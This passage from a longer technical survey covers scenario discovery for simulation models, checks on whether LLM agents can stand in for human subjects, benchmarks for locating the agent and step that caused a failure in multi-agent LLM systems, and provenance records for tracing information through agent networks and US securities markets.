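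The box leaves 21 high-cost runs unexplained. PRIM found no acceptable second box for them, and its best candidate had a density of only 35 percent.

Scenario discovery works the same way for ABMs. *Coasting* (Student, Kramer and Steinmann, 2020) applied it to a simulation of 75 tourism businesses on Curaçao, including 30 hotels and 20 dive operators. Over about 30 simulated years, the businesses pollute the coast, decide whether to clean it up together or alone, and go bankrupt if they run out of resources. The model has 33 inputs besides the random seed, so even two values for each would give 8.6 billion combinations.

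Researchers still use PRIM for policy questions. A study listed in the SSC2025 conference program (2025) uses it to find policy packages for circular business models. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies scenario discovery to the effect of green urbanism on stress.

### Boxes that depend on the sample

PRIM always searches for the best cut, so it can return a condition that reflects only a chance pattern. Repeating the search on random subsets of the runs is one way to check for this. EMA Workbench did this ten times for the energy policy. The three conditions in the last box appeared every time, and a fourth, a high production cost for biofuel, appeared nine times.

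The fourth condition failed a second check and was removed. Without it, 68 of 95 runs (71.6 percent) had high costs. With it, 67 of 87 did. If each of the 87 runs had a 71.6 percent chance of high costs, at least 67 would have them about 16 percent of the time. This probability, the condition's *quasi-p-value*, is too high to rule out chance. The two checks gave different results because the subsets all come from the same 882 runs, so a coincidence in those runs can recur in most of the subsets. The quasi-p-value is also too low, because it doesn't account for how many cuts PRIM tried before choosing one.

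Another algorithm can find different conditions in the same data. EMA Workbench also fitted a decision tree with CART, a standard method that repeatedly splits the runs in two. The tree divided the runs into eight boxes and never used the biomass supply, which had appeared in every repetition of PRIM. Its best box had 60.7 percent coverage and 64.3 percent density. If an input doesn't appear in one algorithm's boxes, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

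*Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) combines many PRIM searches, each using a random selection of inputs. In three published cases, the combined version performed better on new data and was less likely to fit noise. As with a metamodel, the most direct way to check a box is to run the simulation again, at new settings inside and just outside it.

### Boundaries that boxes fit badly

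A box sets a separate limit on each input, but real boundaries often depend on a combination of inputs. The booksellers' prices rise whenever the product of their two factors exceeds 1. Suppose we vary profnath's factor from 0.7 to 1 and bordeebook's from 1 to 1.4. The largest box in which prices always rise has profnath's factor above 0.845 and bordeebook's above 1.183, and it covers only 53 percent of the combinations that make prices rise. An analyst who added the product as an input could cover them all with one condition, but would first have to suspect that the product matters.

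Some algorithms can draw slanted boundaries. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) compared one of these, HHCART(D), with PRIM and CART in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. They used 10,000 points around two known shapes, a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and a barbell, and blurred the edges to imitate random simulation results.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
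|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. HHCART(D) was slightly better than PRIM on both measures for the rectangle, but its rules are harder to read. Its single barbell region requires four inequalities, each combining both inputs. It also failed to find the rectangle's four straight sides, because it considers only a few directions for each split. The result therefore counts against this algorithm more than against slanted boundaries in general. The comparison used only two inputs, and the researchers judged readability by counting regions and rules rather than by asking people to use them.

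### Different rules, the same pattern

A stable box with high coverage and density explains the simulation, but it explains the real system only if the simulation's rules resemble the real ones in the ways that matter. Scenario discovery can't test a rule that every run shares. In the Curaçao model, for example, businesses can close but no new ones can open, so no box can show how much of the decline depends on that assumption.

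Even a model that matches past data perfectly can be wrong about an intervention, because different rules can produce the same aggregate pattern. The booksellers' actual factors made bordeebook's price rise by about 26.8 percent per round, but two sellers who each charged 12.6 percent more than the other would have produced the same growth. If profnath began undercutting by 15 percent, prices would keep rising by 8 percent per round with bordeebook's actual factor, but would fall by about 4 percent per round with a markup of 12.6 percent.

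*Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, a study of the Ancestral Pueblo, points out that any behavior rule is one hypothesis among very many alternatives. Researchers often settle for the most intuitive rule because programming and comparing the alternatives is tedious.

*Pattern-oriented modeling*, which ecologists developed, narrows down the candidate rules by requiring a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once. Modelers choose patterns at different levels, such as individual behavior, group sizes and changes in the total over time. They program several competing rules, run each one, and reject those that miss a pattern. If more than one rule remains, they look for another pattern that the remaining rules predict differently.

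The second pattern in the bookseller case is the ratio between the two prices. Profnath's price was always slightly below bordeebook's previous price, so the two sellers cannot have been using the same markup.

Several weak patterns can be more informative than one strong pattern. Suppose there are 500 wrong rules, and a fifth of them reproduce any given pattern by chance. Testing against one pattern leaves 100 wrong rules, but testing against three independent patterns leaves only four. Related patterns, such as average price and total revenue, add much less because a rule that reproduces one will often reproduce the other. A model with many adjustable inputs is also easier to fit, so a pattern that wasn't used to tune the model is a stronger test.

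Validation can therefore show that a rule is wrong, or that it passed tests that its known rivals failed, but it can't rule out that some other rule would also have passed. The best test of an explanation that will guide action is to use it to predict the effect of a change in the real system before anyone makes the change.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

LLM agents make validation harder because nobody can read their decision rules. In many simulations they also represent people, as in the economy and social network studied by Tang and colleagues. We could use an attribution method to identify exactly which simulated households caused a crisis and still learn little about real households.

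*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that tested the resemblance between simulated agents and people. Some asked people how believable the agents were, some compared the agents' questionnaire answers with human norms, and others compared prices in simulated markets with real ones. Believability is the weakest of these tests, because an agent can be convincing without choosing as a person would. *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations* (2025) discusses comparing agents with a mathematical optimum. The optimum is a precise standard, but people often depart from it, so an agent that matches it may be a poor model of a person.

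Results so far are mixed on whether agents behave like people. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) cites studies in which agents' personality scores were reliable and matched their assigned personalities under suitable prompts. It also cites evidence that language models are less sensitive than people when making decisions, and a 2025 study, too old to have tested today's strongest models, in which larger models did not make more human-like choices. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that attempts to repeat classic experiments, including Milgram's on obedience, uncovered "hyper-accuracy" distortions, in which agents are more accurate than people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) concludes that evidence is accumulating against the assumption that agents reproduce the relevant human behavior. It proposes testing agents against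 effects that have held up in follow-up studies of people.

Repeating a famous experiment has a further weakness, because the result may be in the language model's training data. Cross and Haber (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, therefore add a second stage. They first found that agents needed both individual personas and the ability to reason about what others think to reproduce *third-party punishment*, in which a bystander pays to punish someone who treated another person unfairly. They then simulated new conditions and found that agents punished much less when they were anonymous, but did not stop. They suggest that both reputation and moral motives play a role. The first stage shows what the simulation needs to produce the behavior, but people may produce it differently, so the second stage adds a prediction that an experiment with people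 could test.

Agents that pass individual tests may still be wrong as a group. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a price, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of $20. The error of their average has a standard deviation of about $0.63. If 1,000 agents running on the same language model have errors with the same standard deviation but a correlation of 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about $6.35, ten times as large. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this difference, which could determine whether a simulated market crashes. *ABSClaw* (2026) lists the link between individual behavior and collective outcomes among the field's persistent problems. It adds that when a language model also writes the simulation's code, the order in which agents act and the rules for their interactions become hard to inspect.

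*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that the robustness of these simulations should be checked before scientific claims are drawn from them. At a minimum, an investigator should repeat the simulation with reworded prompts, a different language model and a different order of action. If the crisis disappears or its explanation changes, the explanation reflects those choices rather than society. If the crisis recurs with the same explanation, the explanation is more credible, but different language models are trained on much of the same text and may share the same errors.

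Resemblance to people matters less when the real system also consists of LLM agents. A firm could use the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested, so their behavior in the experiment is direct evidence about such agents. The model version, instructions, tools and surrounding market then have to match those of the real system.

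## Benchmarks for finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a team of LLM agents fails a task, its developers usually have a *trace*, the time-ordered record of the agents' messages, actions and tool results. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an LLM agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, because the effects of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. *Failure attribution* means identifying from the trace the agent and the step responsible. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks of failed tasks in which people have labeled the responsible agent and step. Automatic methods are scored by how often their answers match those labels.

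### The earliest error that mattered

The usual target is the *decisive error*. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The definition assumes that the run continues from the corrected step, so the other agents can react to the correction.

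In this invented trace, a user asks how many people lived in the town of Norwick at the 2021 census. The correct answer is 52,300.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for Norwick's population but doesn't mention the year |
| 2 | Searcher | Reports 48,200, from a page about the 2011 census |
| 3 | Planner | Has instructions to check results against the question, but passes 48,200 on |
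| 4 | Writer | Answers 48,200 |

Suppose the searcher would have found the right figure if the planner had named the year. Correcting step 1 would then make the task succeed. So would correcting step 2, if the searcher looks for the latest census, or step 3, if the planner notices the wrong year and asks again. The writer can't fix the failure because it has no search tool. Each of the first three steps passes the "but for" test of causation, so choosing the earliest means choosing step 1.

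The definition needs to limit corrections to information the agent could have had at the time. If a corrected message could contain any information, the planner could write the answer, 52,300, in its first message, and step 1 would be the decisive error in every failed task. The definition is also unclear when success depends partly on chance. Naming the year might raise the success rate from 20 to 90 percent, but the definition doesn't specify how large an increase is enough.

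Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, they place the failure at the step where that agent misses it. The planner was supposed to do this in the Norwick trace, so the correct answer is step 3 instead of step 1. The planner is at fault under both definitions, but a method that picks step 1 would be wrong on this benchmark despite being right on the other.

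### The first benchmarks

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team led by an orchestrator. Experts agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step for each log. The Magentic-One logs are much harder to diagnose, partly because they average 51.6 steps, compared with 8.7 for the others.

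In the original experiments, an LLM judge read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or searched it by repeatedly halving the part under consideration. Reading the whole log worked better for finding the responsible agent, which requires comparing several agents' behavior, while reading step by step worked better for finding the step, because language models often struggle to retrieve details from a long text. According to Chen and colleagues, the whole-log judge found the right agent in 51 to 54 percent of cases and the right step in about 13 percent.

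*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports that every method did better than random guessing. But in a later comparison by Liao and colleagues, all three methods found the step that caused the failure in 16 to 18 percent of the logs from automatically assembled teams, compared with 19 percent for random guessing.

Another 2025 project, the MAST taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures by kind rather than location. It describes 14 failure modes, drawn from more than 1,600 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* concludes from it that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that MAST's labels, produced by a mixture of human and automated annotation, apply to whole runs, so they can't be used to score a method's choice of step.

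The kind of failure helps a developer choose a repair, but it is harder for methods to identify than the faulty agent. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested both tasks on Aegis-Bench, a separate collection that also has 14 failure modes. On a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, its method scored 86 out of 100 for identifying faulty agents, but only 38 for identifying failure modes and 32 for matching the right mode to the right agent.

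### How the methods search for the step

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal ones. What a method needs besides the trace also matters in practice. An LLM judge needs only the trace, which it can read in one pass or by looking up individual messages as it goes.

FAMAS uses statistics from repeated runs of the failed task. Suppose the Norwick team tries the task 20 times and fails 12 times. The planner omits the year in 11 of the 12 failures but in only one of the eight successes, so the omission is suspicious. If the searcher consults an encyclopedia in all 20 runs, that action doesn't explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. These statistics only show association, so they could mislead if the planner tends to omit the year in the same runs in which it skips its check. The method also requires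 the correct answer to determine which runs succeeded.

Repairing a suspected step and rerunning the system gives more direct evidence of what caused the failure. Chen and colleagues let an LLM propose candidate steps, then rerun the system from those points and check what changes. This requires a working copy of the system.

Other methods build a *dependency graph*, which links each step to later steps that relied on it. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a team of agents that had to find a missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8, one agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. The method first selected step 9, then followed the links in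 both directions and settled on step 12, which the benchmark also labels as decisive.

Wang and colleagues make this choice by estimating how much each correction improves the final answer. For each step, they correct that step and everything before it, keep the later steps as recorded, and have a model predict the outcome. This measures each step's marginal contribution in a single order, as in one row of a Shapley table. Keeping the later steps could favor late errors. In the Norwick trace, the searcher's recorded reply would still contain the 2011 figure even after the planner's step was corrected to name the year, so that correction would get credit only if the model ignored the reply.

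Researchers can also train a model for attribution. *ASCon* presents one small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. It estimates the probability that each step is at fault, using information about the step, the steps around it, and the agent that took it. After training on 3,208 traces from the TracerTraj collection, the model found the right agent in 81.0 percent of 790 test traces and the right step in 63.3 percent. On Who&When, without further training, it found the right agent in 45.7 percent of cases and the right step in 20.1 percent. TracerTraj's labels come from an automated process, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that process.

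### The best scores on Who&When

The table shows results for methods that were not given the correct answer to the task. Jiang and colleagues report only averages for Who&When, but the separate figures for the two kinds of team can be calculated from these.

| Method | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
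| LLM judge, whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF (dependency graph) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.5% | 32.8% | 68.3% | 48.4% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, traces the wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information and marks where errors entered or were corrected. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate repairs would have made the task succeed.

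Liao and colleagues claim that EMFA has the best step accuracy so far, but its lead is small. On the hand-designed team's logs, EMFA found the step in 19 of 58 cases and CHIEF in 17. ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they left out of their comparison, also found 19. On the other 126 logs, ASCon found 61 and EMFA found 63. The two are effectively tied on steps, although EMFA is better at finding the responsible agent in the hand-designed team.

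EMFA's results also depend on the underlying model. The scores in the table are with GPT-4o. With three newer open models, its step accuracy fell to between 25 and 29 percent for the hand-designed team and about 40 percent for the automatic ones. It is odd that newer models did worse, but the prompts and rules may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

ASCon's contribution to the combined result is also puzzling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the right step in 41 of the 184 logs and ASCon alone in 37, but together they found it in 80. Choosing between their two answers could have given at most 78, even if they were never right about the same log. DeepSeek may have benefited from seeing ASCon's probabilities for all the steps instead of only its first choice, or the added list may have helped it keep track of step numbers. Giving it a list of random probabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

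Wang and colleagues' results don't belong in the table because their method uses the correct answer. Across six language models, it found the step that caused the failure in an average of 44.8 percent of the automatic teams' logs and 20.7 percent of the hand-designed team's. The full method took about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for a judge that reads the whole log once. The local search for better candidates took most of the extra time but raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

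### How much fuller traces help

Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 percent of the benchmark's cases. If the Norwick trace omitted the planner's instruction to check results, for example, nobody could tell whether the agent at step 3 had failed to do its job.

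Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed traces with the agents' inputs, tool results and system configuration. It covers Magentic-One, automatically assembled teams, and a single coding agent that they divide into functional parts. These are the results for a judge that could look up parts of the trace and knew the correct answer:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
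| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without system configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Fuller traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 76 percent improvement over the lower score. Inputs mattered more than configuration for finding the step that caused the failure. This makes sense because an agent that reasons badly can write the same message as one that receives bad information.

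Rerunning the system raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or from 67 to 73 correctly identified steps out of 220. This difference is small enough that chance may explain it. The reruns tested only single-step changes, so a more thorough search might raise accuracy further.

Early errors remain hard to find even in full traces. For Magentic-One, the judge found the step that caused the failure 52 percent of the time when the error came latest, but only 8 percent of the time when it came earliest. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later search fails, and by then the trace contains several mistakes that are more obvious.

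More information can also make a trace harder to read. On TraceElephant, judges given the whole trace at once were better at finding the step that caused the failure than judges given it step by step, the opposite of the result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overloaded the step-by-step judge. Model call counts support this for the automatically assembled teams, which averaged 20.5 calls on TraceElephant and 9.6 on Who&When. Magentic-One averaged almost the same number on both, so any extra length in its traces must come from the recorded inputs.

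### When experts name different causes

A benchmark with one correct step per trace assumes that competent people would choose the same step. In and colleagues tested this by giving 289 failed traces to three experts, who worked independently and could mark any number of steps. The experts also explained each choice and described what the agent should have done.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it about 48 percent of the time. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different but reasonable views about how to do the task. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

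Disagreement between experts is a serious problem for scores based on a single answer, because a method can lose a point for choosing a step that a qualified expert would also have chosen. We therefore can't tell whether 33 percent accuracy is poor or close to what a second expert would achieve. Reaching a consensus before publishing the labels produces one answer per trace but hides the disagreement.

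The 56.1 percent figure probably overstates disagreement about the decisive error, because In and colleagues asked for every step that contributed to the failure. All three experts could have agreed on the most important step while one also included minor mistakes that the others considered harmless. Chen and colleagues asked for a single step under a more specific rule. Their annotators' initial agreement was reasonable but far from unanimous, at 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

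In and colleagues also conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for the hand-designed team and 0.79 for automatically assembled ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different developers usually improved the match.

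These results show that models can produce useful lists of suspect steps, but not that they would do better at finding the single decisive step, because the new score gives partial credit for a good ranking. A developer with time to inspect five steps may care more about the ranking, but an automatic repair system that changes only one step needs the top-ranked step to be the right one.

### What a repair test can settle

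Experiments could help resolve some disagreements. Suppose one expert blames the Norwick planner for omitting the year, while another blames the searcher for relying on a single website. A developer could rerun the task 20 times with each repair and 20 times without any change. If the system succeeds 4 times unchanged, 18 times when the planner names the year, and 5 times when the searcher consults a second website, the first explanation has strong support and the second has very little.

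The unchanged runs are necessary because LLM agents may succeed on a second attempt by luck. The developer should also write each repair without using the correct answer, and keep the web pages the same in every run. If a live website had since replaced its 2011 figure, almost any repair would look successful.

If telling the searcher to look for the latest census also leads to 18 successes, the test gives no reason to prefer that repair to naming the year. Someone then has to decide whether the planner should have given clearer instructions or the searcher should have read the original question more carefully. More reruns won't settle this, because it depends on what each agent is responsible for.

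Benchmarks could use the same test to score methods by how often repairing the chosen step makes the task succeed. None of the scores above measures this. Chen and colleagues rerun the system to help choose a step, but score the choice against human labels. Liao and colleagues use a language model to predict the effect of the repair.

### Asking the agents to explain themselves

LLM agents usually communicate in ordinary language, so an investigator can read their messages and ask them why they acted as they did. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes groups of LLM agents unusually easy to inspect for such complex systems. The paper draws on other researchers' work rather than a new experiment. It also warns that agents' accounts can be incomplete or deceptive, and that neither reading their written reasoning nor asking about their motives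 is reliable on its own.

An agent asked after a run to explain its choice may produce its answer from the trace, without any separate record of what led to the choice. If the Norwick searcher explains that it used the 2011 page because nobody had specified a year, that may be true, but anyone reading the trace could give the same explanation. Najarro and colleagues cite evidence that models have some real ability to report on their internal states, but that this ability is limited and depends on the situation.

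The agent's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. The recorded inputs show whether the searcher had seen the user's original question, which included the year. If it had, its explanation is at best incomplete. Rerunning the search with the year in the planner's request would show whether leaving it out made a difference. Fish and colleagues similarly tested their pricing agents' notes about price wars.

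The same caution applies to explanations from an LLM judge. In and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the judges' reasoning against the experts', and the averages ranged from 6.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The criteria included agreement with the experts and consistency with the trace, but nobody tested whether the suggested actions would have saved the task. A judge could therefore score well with an explanation that sounds right to an expert but doesn't identify what caused the failure.

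## Tracing information through networks of agents

A trace lists events in the order they happened, which is enough for a person to follow the four steps of the Norwick task. It helps much less when one agent saves its answer in a shared file, other agents reuse the file, and an error turns up weeks later in a document the first agent never saw. An investigator then needs the document's *provenance*, a record of which inputs, steps and actors produced it. Provenance links each item to the items it came from, so the investigator can follow one figure back to its sources and ignore unrelated events.

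### One figure's route into a report

The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, published a general format for these records called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing such as a file, a web page or an idea. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and in PROV it can be a person or an organization as well as a program. The main relations are that an activity *used* an entity, that an entity *was generated by* an activity, and that one entity *was derived from* another.

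Suppose three LLM agents write a report on medical care in Norwick, which has 20 doctors. The searcher again finds the 2011 population of 48,200 instead of the 2021 figure of 52,300. The record contains three activities:

| Activity | Agent | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Searcher | Web page | Note giving 48,200 residents |
| Analysis | Analyst | Note; list of doctors | Table giving 2,410 residents per doctor; budget forecast |
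| Writing | Writer | Table | Report |

In the graph, arrows run from each entity to the activity that generated it, and from each activity to the entities it used, so they all point back in time. From the report, they lead to the writing, then the table, then the analysis. The path splits at the analysis. One branch ends at the list of doctors, and the other continues through the note and the search to the web page.

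A reader who knows that the ratio should be 2,615 can run a *backward query*, which follows the arrows from the report and returns the table, the note, the list and the web page. The query limits what someone has to check, though it doesn't identify the error. The list is correct, and so is the web page, which gives 48,200 as the figure for 2011. The note leaves out the year, so the error entered during the search.

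A *forward query* follows the arrows in the opposite direction to find everything the error may have affected. Starting from the note, it returns the table, the report and the budget forecast. The forecast is the most useful result, because a person who had read only the report would not know the forecast existed.

### Recording prompts and responses

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with specific categories for prompts and calls to a language model. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response that is attributed to the agent. The same graph also includes ordinary data and computing tasks, so an investigator can trace a wrong result back to the exact prompt behind it.

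A programmer records a tool's inputs and outputs by adding one line of code above the tool's definition. The programmer also adds a wrapper around the language model to save every prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. A central service combines these records with those from other software while the system runs.

The test case comes from metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Sensors collect data at the printer, a supercomputer simulates the next layer under different control settings, and an agent chooses a setting with help from GPT-4o in the cloud. Souza and colleagues show five example queries, including ones that trace a decision back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising choice, and find the later steps that a decision influenced.

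They ran these queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They call the evaluation preliminary and did not measure how much the recording slows the system or how many links it misses. The test shows that one graph can hold records from a laboratory, a supercomputer and a cloud service, but not that people find errors faster or more reliably with it.

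The printing case also shows a weakness of forward queries. Each decision uses the previous one, so if the agent makes a mistake at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print, the query returns all 998 later decisions, including any that would have been the same without the mistake.

### Making the record part of the work

PROV-AGENT observes a system that would run in the same way without it. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose *execution lineage*, in which the system uses the graph to decide what to run. Each step declares its inputs in advance and cannot read anything else. The system also gives each step an identity:

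identity = hash(the step's specification, its inputs, the identities of the steps it depends on)

A *hash* is a short code calculated from data, which in practice changes whenever the data change. The system reuses a step's saved output unless the step's identity has changed, in which case it runs the step again. Correcting the year in the Norwick search would change the identities of the search, the analysis and the writing, so all three would run again, while an unrelated section on hospitals would stay as it was.

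Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, tested this on a policy memo about expanding remote medical care. They compared it with two ordinary agent loops, which each received the old memo and the current sources and wrote an updated version. One loop also received a description of what had changed. All three systems used GPT-5.2 and ran three times per task.

In the first task, the only change concerned staff recruitment, which had no bearing on the memo. The graph system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. The loops rewrote it in all six of their runs and added irrelevant recruitment material in five. In the second task, someone added a budget constraint to an intermediate document. Every system included the constraint in the final memo, but the loops scored 0.5 out of 1 for consistency between the memo and the intermediate documents, while the graph system scored 1. The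 graph system was slower on this task, taking 74 seconds compared with 31 and 39 for the loops.

The first result follows almost directly from the design, since the graph already specified that the memo did not depend on recruitment. The loops had to infer this, and in the second task they also had no list of the intermediate documents that needed updating. The experiment therefore shows the value of a correct graph but doesn't test an incorrect one. If the graph's designer had left out a real dependency, the system would have preserved an outdated memo in the same way.

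### What current systems leave out

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on agent records and finds that most systems cover only part of the route from source to outcome. Monitoring tools log prompts, tool calls and messages, but often leave the connections between them implicit. Citation tools link claims in a final answer to retrieved passages, but usually ignore how other tools and agents shaped the answer. Some security tools trace individual values into a tool call, for example to check whether an email's recipient came from the user or from a web page.

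Information is especially hard to trace once an agent stores it in memory. An agent may save a note and reuse it a month later, but memory systems rarely keep a full history of where an item came from and what it later affected. Security tools can recover some of these links during a run, but the links are lost when the session ends.

None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the complete chain from sources and tool results, through memory and messages, to the final answer and any repair. There is also no agreed way to measure what share of the real dependencies a record contains. One obstacle is that a single run can have several defensible dependency graphs. For instance, annotators may disagree about whether a passage that an agent received but didn't need counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest scoring each link separately and giving more weight to links on which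 annotators agree. Their own ratings had no independent second coder. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside their catalog.

### A record of US securities orders

A much larger system traces orders through US securities markets, where many traders are programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted Rule 613 in July 2012, after the 2010 flash crash. The rule required exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT tracks each order across all markets from its creation through routing, changes and cancellation or execution, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026).

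Before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), regulators had several audit trails, but combining them was slow and error-prone. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that records can be linked only if they share key fields, such as a common order identifier, and that some sources shared no such fields or none that were precise enough. The SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that it was fully in place.

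The 2016 plan projected more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and actual volumes have been significantly higher. In 2016, the SEC estimated annual operating costs of $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Even at the planned volume, that budget is less than two thousandths of a cent per record. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* gives a budget of about $156 million for 2026, after a series of cuts.

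Some of the savings came from linking and keeping less data. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) describes an order that ended the requirement to routinely produce preliminary links on the day after each trade. Regulators now get the final links five trading days after the trade unless they ask for earlier ones. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete all data more than three years old. An investigator who discovers an old problem may therefore find the records deleted.

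The original plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in one place. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* recounts how SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, has long objected to the privacy risks. The SEC dropped social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the operators remove the personal data already collected. Regulators can still follow an order, but they need older systems to identify the person behind it.

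The CAT's future is also unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement in July 2025. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reported that the exchanges told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback" if the system disappeared. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to replace Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same information as before, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

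The CAT shows that tracing across thousands of separate programs is possible when a regulator requires everyone to report in a common format. But it traces orders rather than the decisions behind them, so if one program sells because it saw another's sale, the CAT records both orders and their times but not that the first caused the second.

### Dependency and influence

The same problem applies to documents. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint and generated the painting, but most people would not say the painting was derived from that paint. PROV therefore treats a chain of use and generation as necessary but not sufficient for derivation, and does not specify how to establish what else derivation requires.

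An LLM agent may similarly receive ten documents and ignore nine, but the graph still has ten arrows. This matters a great deal to someone assigning responsibility, though less to someone recalling contaminated documents, who would rather check too many than miss one.

An input influenced an agent's output only if the output would have been different without it, and more detailed logs don't show that. Wang and colleagues recommend removing one input, replaying the step and checking whether the output changes. They cite AgenTracer, which used replays and deliberately inserted faults to label the steps responsible for failures. This shows that the method is practical for systems that can be rerun. Asking the agent which documents it used requires no rerun but gives weaker evidence.

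Each test needs many replays when outputs vary by chance. Testing ten documents with 20 replays each takes 200 replays, plus 20 with nothing removed. Removing one document at a time can also miss redundant sources, such as two documents that both give Norwick's population as 48,200. Testing every pair would take another 900 replays.

### Paraphrased information

If no one recorded the links during the run, an investigator may try to reconstruct them by searching for matching text. This works when an agent copies "48,200 residents" but fails when the next agent writes "just under 50,000 people". A search for the original figure would also miss the report's ratio of 2,410 residents per doctor, which depends on that figure.

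PROV-AGENT and execution lineage both record each link as it forms, which avoids the need for matching. However, they typically link whole messages or documents. If a report makes 50 claims and a web page contributed to one, the graph connects the page to the report but doesn't identify the claim.

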